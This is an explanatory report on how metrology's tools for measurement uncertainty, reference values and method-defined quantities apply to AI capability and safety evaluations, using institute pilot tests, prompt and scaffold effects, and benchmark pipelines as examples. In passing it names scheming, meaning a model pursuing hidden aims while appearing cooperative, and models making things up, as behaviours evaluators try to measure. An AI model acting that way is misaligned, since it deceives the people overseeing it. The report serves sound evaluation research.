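# Lessons from metrology for AI evaluations that have no accepted reference standard

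## What metrology does when no true value is available

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Metrologists define quantities, state how uncertain a measured value is, and check that laboratories in different countries get compatible results. AI evaluations are tests that developers, governments and independent groups run to find out what an AI model can do and whether it behaves safely. In both fields, often nobody knows the right answer to check a result against, and competent people who measure the same thing get different numbers.

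In a pilot exercise in late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the UK at 94.8 and the US at 96.4. The teams shared code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers from the model's output and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2.

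On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension set that includes unanswerable questions, the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 77.5 for Singapore, 73.3 for the UK and 82.7 for the US. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time tuning its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic instructions. This time no bug explained the gap, and no standard determines which of the three scores is correct.

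### Error, uncertainty and the missing true value

Metrologists have a settled vocabulary for cases where no true value is available. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organisations, maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which defines the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), which explains how to quantify measurement uncertainty. The definitions here follow the VIM's third edition, JCGM (2012). They may change slightly, since a draft revision, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went out for a vote between April and July 2026.

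The *measurand* is the quantity that somebody intends to measure, together with the conditions that define it. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. If the room is at 23 °C, the rod is longer, and the metrologist has to correct for that. By this definition, the three SQuAD2.0 scores look more like measurements of three different quantities than repeated measurements of one. The three quantities are the model's performance with tuned instructions, with basic instructions, and with basic instructions plus four worked examples.

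*Error* is the measured value minus a reference value. In the older "error approach", a measurement is an estimate of a single true value and differs from it by a random part and a systematic part. The true value is unknowable in practice, so the error is too, and there is no agreed rule for combining the two parts.

The "uncertainty approach" starts from what the measurer knows. A measurement yields a range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, if nobody has made a mistake. In 1980 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) recommended expressing every source of doubt as a variance, whether the estimate came from statistics (Type A) or from other knowledge such as a calibration certificate (Type B). The variances then combine by the ordinary rules of probability, and the resulting standard deviation is the *standard uncertainty*, written *u*. The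 GUM set out the full method in 1993.

GSM8K offers an easy calculation. Its test set has 1,319 problems. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* problems correctly, and the problems count as a random draw from a larger pool, then

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the American result this gives √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 percentage points, and for the British one 0.6. These match the ± figures the two institutes reported. The institutes did not define those figures, but they appear to cover only the variation due to which problems happened to be in the set. No one could have detected a faulty answer parser from them. Metrologists use the term *dark uncertainty* for spread between laboratories that the stated uncertainties do not explain.

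Even the most careful measurement has some uncertainty, because any definition of the quantity being measured contains a finite amount of detail and is therefore consistent with more than one value. JCGM calls the resulting spread definitional uncertainty. The GUM treats it as negligible and so refers to an "essentially unique" value. That assumption is fair for a steel rod but poor for "the reading comprehension of Llama-3.1 405B", as a gap of more than nine points between two reasonable sets of instructions suggests.

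*Repeatability* is the agreement among results when the same operator repeats the same procedure with the same equipment, in the same place and within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the agreement among results when such conditions change. A laboratory can have excellent repeatability and poor reproducibility. Singapore's first GSM8K run is probably an example, because the same parser and length limit would have produced a score close to 89.9 each time. An evaluator (an organisation that runs AI evaluations) that reruns its own test five times learns only about repeatability.

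A *reference value* is a value that people accept as the basis for judging other results. It may come from a better instrument or from a convention, such as the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 m/s². When neither is available, laboratories have to derive the reference value from their own results.

### How national institutes compare their standards

Each country has a national metrology institute that maintains its measurement standards. In 1999 the institutes of 38 states and two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, under which they recognise one another's calibration certificates. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a summary by Japan's metrology institute, AIST. The institutes base this recognition on evidence, mainly from a programme of *key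 comparisons*.

*Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), sets out the rules for key comparisons. An expert committee picks a quantity that tests the main techniques in a field, and one institute, the pilot, writes the protocol. Participants typically take turns measuring the same stable object, called the travelling standard, and each sends the pilot a value with a full account of its uncertainty. The draft report excludes any value submitted without an uncertainty. The pilot computes the key comparison reference value from these results, using a method that the protocol normally specifies before anyone measures. Each institute then receives a *degree of equivalence*, which is its difference from the reference value together with an expanded uncertainty for that difference (usually twice the standard uncertainty,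 for about 95 per cent confidence).

When no better reference is available, metrologists can judge laboratories against a *consensus value* computed from the laboratories' own results. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) recounts that in 1889 the BIPM compared the national copies of the kilogram with one metal prototype, which was correct by definition. Today the kilogram is defined through a constant of nature, the Planck constant, and laboratories realise it with their own apparatus. They use Kibble or joule balances, which weigh against electrical power or energy, or X-ray measurements of silicon crystals. There is no superior kilogram to check these realisations against, so the first key comparison of them, reported in 2020, used a consensus value as its reference. That value differed by −0.0188 mg from the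 mass unit maintained by the BIPM's working standards, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0075 mg.

The BIPM regards each such value as a close approximation of the true one. Much of that confidence comes from the variety of methods. Measurements made with a balance and with a silicon crystal are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but there is less reason to expect this of evaluators who run the same questions through the same software. A later BIPM proposal for revising the rules notes that a committee may conclude in exceptional cases that no reference value is appropriate, and the report then gives only the differences between pairs of institutes.

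Physical laboratories also rely on traceability, a documented chain of calibrations linking a result to a stated reference such as the kilogram. Most AI scores have no such chain.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

An evaluation uses a set of *items*, each a question or a task. A *harness* is the software that sends the items to the model and scores the responses; the 2024 pilot used two, Moonshot and Inspect. To test the model as an agent, the evaluator adds a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) defines agents as programmes that "autonomously reason, plan, use tools, and execute tasks".

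Some outputs, such as maths answers, are easy to mark against a key. For free text, evaluators often use a *judge model*, a second language model that grades the first. The *score* is the final summary of the results, usually a percentage. Two evaluators can make different choices about each of these parts.

Evaluations also differ in purpose. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, while a *safety evaluation* measures harmful behaviour or resistance to it, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that safety evaluations involve a value judgement that capability evaluations do not. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than its predecessor GPT-2, but may still rate worse on safety because it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The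 distinction is not always clear. The three institutes used SQuAD2.0, which appears to be a reading test, to gauge the model's tendency to make things up.

Safety scores also depend on how often harmful requests occur outside the test. Yu and colleagues take refusal rates for Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku model and multiply the share of requests it did not refuse by how often such requests appear in real conversations. The model refused 95.1 per cent of prompts on hate and toxicity and 80.6 per cent on violence and extremism, so its failure rates differ about fourfold. After weighting, the estimated exposures are roughly 7 and 150 per 100,000 queries, a more than twentyfold difference. (Their table gives the second figure as 1.15 per 100, which does not follow from their formula.) Refusal rate and exposure are different measures, though evaluators may call either one "safety".

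### From benchmarks to a measurement theory

The argument for treating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments goes back at least to *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019). The three Google researchers complained that people in AI compare two systems on a dataset without asking whether the dataset is precise enough to detect the difference between them. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that human raters had scored for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers evaluate a system by reporting the rank correlation between its predictions and the raters' average scores.

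Four published systems had scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 on WS353. When each system was correlated with each rater separately, the average correlations fell to between 0.498 and 0.562, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13 across raters. No pair of systems differed significantly (p-values from 0.19 to 0.72), so Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems.

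That conclusion is probably too strong. The published t-values match a test that treats each system's thirteen correlations as a separate sample, although they come from the same thirteen raters for all four systems. Comparing the systems rater by rater would remove much of the noise. The team also collected new ratings two more times, and the four systems kept the same order both times.

The fresh ratings better support a different lesson, which is that changing the instrument preserved the systems' rankings but shifted their absolute scores. On the second repeat, the best system scored 0.670, below the worst system's score on the original data. Switching from one set of ratings to another changed scores by up to 0.18, while the best and worst systems were only 0.10 apart on the original. Some of the change came from changes in the world. For example, the pair "Arafat" and "peace" was rated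 6.73 in the original and 1.19 in the first repeat.

Several later authors have called for a more systematic approach. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) describes AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices" and outlines a formal theory for determining which numerical scales suit which properties. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US standards institute NIST write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and they look to metrology for methods. Their post is largely a list of open questions, including how to combine the results of different evaluations. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Britain's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory, offers its services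 but acknowledges that rigorous metrology is slow compared with AI development and that most such institutes lack expertise in the social side of AI systems.

The fullest count of current practice comes from Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and coded them by hand:

| Feature of the benchmark | Number of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty in some form | 198 | 94% |
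| Uses a fixed, predefined dataset | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks already known | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single-turn exchanges in isolation | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions in an established framework, regulation or societal standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. Not every row describes a fault. A pass/fail proportion is a good measurement with a known standard uncertainty, as the GSM8K arithmetic showed, and two evaluators need a fixed dataset to test the same thing. The first and sixth rows are more worrying. Nearly all the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, and they usually report a point estimate without a confidence interval. And if only 79 of 210 tie their definitions to anything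 outside the benchmark, then for most of them, two evaluators who disagree about what counts as "harmful" have no external reference to settle the disagreement.

### Whether psychometrics is the better model

Perrier suggests dividing AI evaluation between metrology and psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers skills and traits from people's answers to tests. Physical signals from hardware suit metrology. Behaviour such as scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative) may have more in common with what psychometricians measure, since a disposition to scheme has no unit and nobody can observe it directly.

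Welty and colleagues noticed that metrology has no concept of *validity*, the extent to which a score represents what it is meant to represent, so they borrowed the idea from psychometrics. JCGM assumes common principles of measurement across physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering, but does not list psychology. The VIM includes a patient's pain on a scale from zero to five, but as an *ordinal quantity*, whose values can be ranked but whose differences have no physical meaning. If a model's deceptiveness is also ordinal, it is hard to justify averaging several evaluators' ratings of it, quoting a standard deviation, or using most methods for computing a consensus value.

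The evidence an evaluator needs depends on what they take the measurand to be. The share of 500 specified scenarios in which a model gives a false answer, under stated settings, is a ratio of counts, and metrological methods apply to it easily. "This model is deceptive" is a claim about a trait, and supporting it requires psychometric evidence that the scenarios give consistent results and that the score predicts behaviour elsewhere. Many psychometric methods are hard to apply to AI, however, because they rely on large samples of separate test-takers, and the leading models are few and often closely related.

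For most evaluations, then, the two disciplines address different questions. The three institutes could have fixed one prompt for SQuAD2.0, repeated their runs and agreed to within half a point, but that agreement would not have helped establish whether an F1 score on reading passages measures a model's tendency to make things up.

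## Deciding exactly what the evaluation measures

A better instrument cannot remove definitional uncertainty. JCGM calls this uncertainty the practical minimum for any measurement of the quantity, and notes that any change in the detail of the definition changes that minimum. For example, no steel cylinder is perfectly round, so "the diameter" has a range of correct values. If the customer asks for the mean of twelve diameters at mid-height, the minimum uncertainty shrinks. But if the cylinder has to slide into a sleeve, the customer needed the largest diameter, which the mean does not give.

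Evaluators face the same trade-off. The question "How good is this model at fixing software bugs?" has many defensible answers. Specifying the tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the spending limit leaves far fewer answers, but it also narrows the claim.

### When the procedure is part of the definition

Metrologists define some quantities by the procedure used to measure them. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a diamond cone or a carbide ball into metal under a small force, then a large one, then the small one again. The hardness depends on how much deeper the indenter sits under the second small force than under the first. Low, Gettings and colleagues (1999) write in *Rockwell Hardness* that Rockwell hardness is not a fundamental physical property and that no independent way of measuring it exists. The international vocabulary allows for such cases, since ISO's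 text says the reference that gives a number its meaning can be a measurement procedure.

Industrial hardness standards permit a range of values for many settings. This suits factories but causes avoidable disagreements between national metrology institutes. *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) describes how a working group of those institutes tightened the definitions. Researchers varied one setting at a time and recorded how much the measured hardness changed. Metal keeps creeping under a steady force, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the group chose the longest holding times that the industrial standards allow, where a small timing error affects the result least. The group considered going outside the industrial limits for more stability, but stayed within them to keep its definitions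 aligned with what factories measure.

In 2021 the group had still not agreed how to specify the elasticity of the carbide balls, which affects the result. One suggestion was to keep a common stockpile of balls for every institute to use. The AI equivalent would be to share the scaffold's code instead of describing it.

Octane numbers also depend on a procedure. Under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Research Octane Number of Spark-Ignition Engine Fuel* (2025), a laboratory burns the fuel in a standard single-cylinder engine and finds the blend of reference fuels that knocks equally hard. That blend's composition determines the rating. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Motor Octane Number of Spark-Ignition Engine Fuel* (2025) uses the same kind of engine to predict performance under severe conditions instead of mild ones. Typical commercial car fuels rate 88 to 101 on the first test and 80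 to 90 on the second, and both ratings can be correct because they apply to different conditions.

A benchmark score also doesn't exist apart from a procedure, so in a sense it is always method-defined. But most benchmarks fix much less of the procedure than the hardness standards do. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as benchmarks get. *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, lists four popular implementations of it. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

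Epoch then ran a rough version of the hardness group's test, varying the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and repeating a single setup gave a similar spread. That spread could mask a real effect of two or three points, but the loose definition probably matters little here. When the setup can change a score by ten points, the benchmark's name refers to many different quantities, and the score has no clear meaning until the evaluator publishes a procedure that somebody else could carry out.

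Even when the method defines what is measured, a laboratory can apply it incorrectly. According to Eurachem's measurement uncertainty leaflet *Treatment of an observed bias*, such a method has zero bias by definition, but the laboratory's own bias still needs attention. Singapore's first GSM8K score, before the debugging, had this kind of laboratory bias.

### Typical or best performance

The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the network of AI safety institutes) recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they run anything. An evaluator who wants to know what customers will experience needs to measure typical performance, with ordinary prompts and settings, but one who wants to know whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network needs to measure something close to the best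 performance a determined user could get. Evaluators experiment with prompts, reasoning effort and other settings to bring out the level of ability they want to measure, a process they call *capability elicitation*.

Best performance is hard to use as a measurand because, taken literally, it is the maximum score over every possible prompt and setting. Nobody can search them all, so an elicited score falls short of the maximum by an unknown amount. A more usable definition includes the search, such as the score after two engineers have spent a week tuning prompts on questions outside the test. A second evaluator could try to reproduce that score, although teams of engineers vary more than the diamond cones used in hardness tests.

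The questions have to be separate because tuning on the ones that produce the final score inflates it. As a starting point, the guide suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result, though it adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. On a small benchmark, this split makes the reported result much more uncertain. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 of its 198 questions, and for a model that gets 77 per cent right, using only those 50 doubles the standard uncertainty from 3 percentage points to 6.

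The rule for combining several attempts at an item also changes the measurand. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 30 per cent on an item, and the evaluator allows five attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 83 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is 16 per cent. The 83 per cent figure is appropriate for an attacker who can check each attempt and needs only one that works, but it would badly mislead a user who asks once and trusts the answer.

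The guide recommends that evaluators always grade outputs the same way when they compare models. They may still give each model a different prompt if they want to measure its best performance.

### These questions or questions like them

An evaluator also has to decide whether the result is about the items in the benchmark or about a wider population of similar items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right on a single run, and let the benchmark have $n$ items. Then

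$$A_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}[p_i]$$

where the expectation covers the whole population from which the items are supposedly a random draw. The usual estimate is the same for both: run every item $K$ times and average all the results. The uncertainties are different. If runs and items are independent,

$$u_{\text{bench}}^2 = \frac{W}{nK} \qquad\qquad u_{\text{gen}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

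Here $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same item, and $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ between items.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items. A model always solves 120 of them, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 50 half the time. Its expected accuracy is 72.5 per cent, $W$ is 0.0625 and $B$ is about 0.137.

| Runs per item | Standard uncertainty, benchmark accuracy | Standard uncertainty, generalized accuracy |
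|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.6 points |

Extra runs measure more precisely how the model does on these 200 items, but they don't show how it would have done on 200 others. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for choosing $K$, which is to stop adding runs when $W/K$ is much smaller than the variance between items. That rule is sensible for generalized accuracy, but each extra run still improves an estimate of benchmark accuracy.

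With one run per item, $B + W$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall accuracy, and the generalized formula reduces to the one that gave 0.5 points for the American GSM8K result. That formula's interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows with GPQA-Diamond. Some pairs of models there may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When two evaluators run the same items on the same model, the narrower uncertainty applies because the choice of items cannot explain a gap between their results.

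Two tests with the same average can differ in $B$ and $W$. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table questions than on the logic questions, but the table questions differed more from one another. With equal numbers of questions, repeated runs would therefore narrow the generalized interval more for the logic task.

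Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random effect. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. Such intervals do not account for uncertainty about the population itself. GPQA-Diamond's questions are not a random sample from a list of all graduate-level science questions, and "similar questions" defines the population only loosely.

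Benchmark accuracy can also be ambiguous if some items are left out. Epoch reports that, because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A model that scores 70 per cent on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

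The same choice arises for judge models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) tests three language models, using four prompts, as raters of whether second-language responses are socially appropriate. The reliability coefficient was 0.93 when the three models were taken to represent any capable judge, and 0.98 when the claim covered only those three. A report can legitimately use the 0.98 figure if it states that its claim is limited to those models.

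### Three scores for one model on SQuAD2.0

The Singapore AI Safety Institute explains that in the 2024 joint exercise, the three institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for the SQuAD2.0 reading test to see how much the prompts affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
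| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive, tuned for the test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If the ± figures are standard uncertainties, the 9.4-point difference between the American and British scores has a standard uncertainty of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 points. The difference is about nineteen times its uncertainty, so chance does not explain it.

There is a good case that the institutes measured three different quantities. They recorded how they had prompted the model, and each setup measures something that somebody might want to know. The British score is closer to what a user gets from a plain request, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with help. Similarly, a fuel can score 92 on one octane test and 83 on the other without either test being wrong.

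It is harder to show that the institutes measured the three quantities well. No two institutes ran the same procedure, so nobody can separate the effect of the prompts from that of a possible software fault. On GSM8K, all three institutes had used eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and two had used the same examples, but their first scores still differed by more than six points. On SQuAD2.0, the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions at once, so even a faultless run would not show which change helped.

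If the measurand is instead the model's tendency to make things up, the choice of prompt is incidental, and the three scores are estimates of the same quantity. Their standard deviation is 4.7 points, more than ten times the larger ± figure. Because the teams deliberately chose different prompts, this is only a rough guide to the definitional uncertainty, but it is a better guide than ±0.4. On this reading, the institutes measured the quantity badly, and more runs would not have helped.

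The numbers are acceptable as three prompt-specific F1 scores, each from a single evaluator, but they are poor evidence about the model's general tendency to invent answers. One of the institutes' remedies was to report the distribution of scores across prompting strategies. This suits the broader claim, but someone first has to decide which strategies to include.

### How far scaffolds move a score

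For agents, the scaffold often matters more than any other choice. Epoch found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more examples, using "harness" for what this report calls a scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software work, six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent under one standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. The highest scorer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4 per cent under Claude Code, the company's own coding product. These figures are second-hand, from a leaderboard published by the software vendor Morph.

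Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not retry or recover from errors, while the full one checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
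|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. This ratio is less informative than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues picked models close together on a leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, which made a high ratio likely. They do not claim that the ratio is universal.

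The six reported reversals of rank in nine comparisons are weaker evidence still. GLM-5.1's lead over Kimi K2.6 under the minimal scaffold is half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Suppose these models are as erratic as the hypothetical one above, with a 50% chance of success on a quarter of the tasks. Each score then has a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points. No gap between two models under the same scaffold is more than twice that 2.5 points. The gains from the minimal to the full scaffold, between 8.5 and 13.0 points, are all more than three times it, so the scaffold effect is real, though the reversals may not be.

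### Whether a model has a score of its own

Zhang and colleagues argue that people read an agent benchmark score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a property of the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold. They hold that only the last reading is well defined. This is a fair criticism of leaderboards that do not name the scaffold, because the definitional uncertainty of their scores can easily exceed the gaps between the leading models.

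This is too strong as a general claim. Fuel knocks only in an engine, yet the octane number is a usable property of the fuel because every laboratory tests it in the same kind of engine. Similarly, "this model's score under version 2 of this scaffold" is a well-defined property of the model. Zhang and colleagues accept this in practice, since they endorse comparisons that hold one scaffold fixed, as well as grids like their own.

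It matters more whether a ranking under the standard scaffold holds under others. If every scaffold added the same number of points to every model, any scaffold would give the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds don't work this way, and one of their examples is a search tool that reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro. But they also report that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models had the tool, they must have been nearly tied without it.

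The figures they quote from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models under several scaffolds, are more mixed. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, switching from a software-engineering scaffold to a general-purpose one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22, but OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48. A standard scaffold can therefore preserve the comparison between some models and badly distort it for others, and the only way to find out which has happened is to try a second scaffold.

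ASTM's standards deal with a similar problem by using a formula that predicts a fuel's performance on the road from its research and motor octane numbers. The formula's coefficients vary from one vehicle population to another. Nobody has yet established such a formula for scaffolds.

Epoch advises using a standard scaffold, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier of capability. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning to the test. This seems right, and it means that an evaluator should choose the scaffold to suit the decision. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should test the strongest agent it can build, since an attacker has no reason to stick to a standard scaffold. A company choosing a coding assistant should test the product it would install. An evaluator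 who has to produce both a ranking and a risk assessment needs two scores, each with the scaffold included in its name.

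## Listing the sources of uncertainty in one evaluation

After deciding what a score refers to, an evaluator can list everything that might have changed the number. Metrologists call this list an *uncertainty budget* when it includes the size of each source's contribution. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core text of the GUM, gives the rules for drawing one up. JCGM (2023) now lists that text as one part of a larger set. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) condenses the rules for staff at the US standards institute.

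### The GUM procedure

One of the GUM's examples is a voltmeter. An engineer takes repeated readings of a voltage, and they average 0.928571 V. The first step is to write a *measurement model*, an equation that connects the result to its inputs:

$$V = \bar{V} + \Delta V$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the average reading and $\Delta V$ is a correction for the meter's error. The engineer's best estimate of $\Delta V$ is zero, but that estimate is uncertain, so the correction needs its own entry.

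The second step is to find a standard uncertainty for each input. For $\bar{V}$ the engineer uses statistics (Type A), and the scatter of the readings gives 12 µV. The engineer can't estimate the uncertainty of $\Delta V$ from the scatter, because every reading came from the same meter. For $\Delta V$ the engineer uses other knowledge (Type B), here the manufacturer's specification, which bounds the error at ±15 µV. The engineer has no reason to prefer any value within those bounds and treats them all as equally likely. The standard deviation of this flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, or 8.7 µV. Taylor and Kuyatt list other conversions, such as dividing the half-width of a quoted 95 per cent interval by 1.96. They also warn that a Type A figure based on a few readings is not necessarily more reliable than a well-founded Type B one.

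The third step combines the entries. For a general model $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_N)$,

$$u_c^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 u_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\, u_i u_j\, r_{ij}$$

where $c_i$ is the change in the result per unit change in input $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors in inputs $i$ and $j$. For the voltmeter both $c$ values are 1 and the errors are independent, so the combined standard uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or 15 µV. Because the squares add, small entries hardly matter. An entry a third the size of the largest one raises the total by only 5 per cent.

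The second sum, which contains the covariance terms, matters when errors have a common cause. Suppose a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and joins them in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total resistance would be 0.32 ohms. But an error in the standard shifts all ten the same way, so the uncertainty is 1 ohm.

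Finally, the engineer multiplies $u_c$ by a *coverage factor* $k$ to get an expanded uncertainty $U$. A $k$ of 2 gives about 95 per cent confidence if the distribution is roughly normal and $u_c$ is itself well known. If $u_c$ rests on few readings, $k$ has to be larger. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{u_c^4}{\sum_i c_i^4 u_i^4 / \nu_i}$$

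For a simple average, the degrees of freedom $\nu_i$ are the number of readings minus one. An evaluator with nine runs and no other components in the uncertainty budget would have 8 degrees of freedom, for which NIST gives a coverage factor $k$ of 2.3.

### A measurement model for a benchmark score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, wrote down a model of this kind for AI. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, on ten language models. They describe the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as the output of five stages:

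$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The innermost stage, $D$, is the dataset. $P$ turns its questions into prompts, and $I$ runs the model on those prompts with a particular randomness setting, output limit and server. $E$ extracts an answer from each output and scores it, and $A$ combines the scores.

This makes a good checklist, but nobody can differentiate a score with respect to a prompt, so the formula provides no $c_i$. The GUM allows for this: the measurer can change one input, hold the others fixed and record how far the result moves. The evaluator can then approximate the pipeline by a sum,

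$$S = \bar{S} + \delta_{\text{items}} + \delta_{\text{runs}} + \delta_{\text{prompt}} + \delta_{\text{extraction}} + \delta_{\text{judge}} + \delta_{\text{provider}} + \delta_{\text{resources}}$$

in which each $\delta$ has a best estimate of zero and a $c$ of 1. The scaffold has no term, on the assumption that the definition of the measurand names it. The sum also assumes that the effects simply add up, which is only roughly true. A strict answer parser may cost nothing until a new prompt makes the model format its answers differently.

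Berriche and colleagues measured the effects in two ways. In *re-scoring*, they kept the model's stored outputs and changed only a later stage, such as the extraction rule. In *re-generation*, they changed an earlier stage and ran the model again. Re-scoring isolates the effect exactly and takes little work for anyone who has saved the raw outputs. Outsiders often can't do either for a published score. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings in the audit (nine for each benchmark).

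### Correcting faults before budgeting

The largest effects in the audit don't belong in an uncertainty budget. On RedSage-Bench, the same outputs from a cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3 per cent when they had to match the answer exactly, and 80.0 per cent when only the start had to match.

Treating this 79.7-point gap as uncertainty would give a useless result. A flat distribution between the two scores has its centre at 40 and a standard uncertainty of 23 points, so the result would be 40 ± 46, centred on a value that nobody has reason to believe. An evaluator could probably see what had gone wrong by reading twenty of the outputs.

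Under the GUM, an evaluator corrects for every recognised systematic effect that matters and budgets only for the uncertainty of the correction. The GUM's uncertainties are not meant to cover blunders. Suppose the evaluator adopts the looser matching rule, then marks 100 outputs by hand and finds that the rule wrongly rejects two of them. The correction is +2 points, and its standard uncertainty of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4 points, goes into the budget in place of the original 80-point problem.

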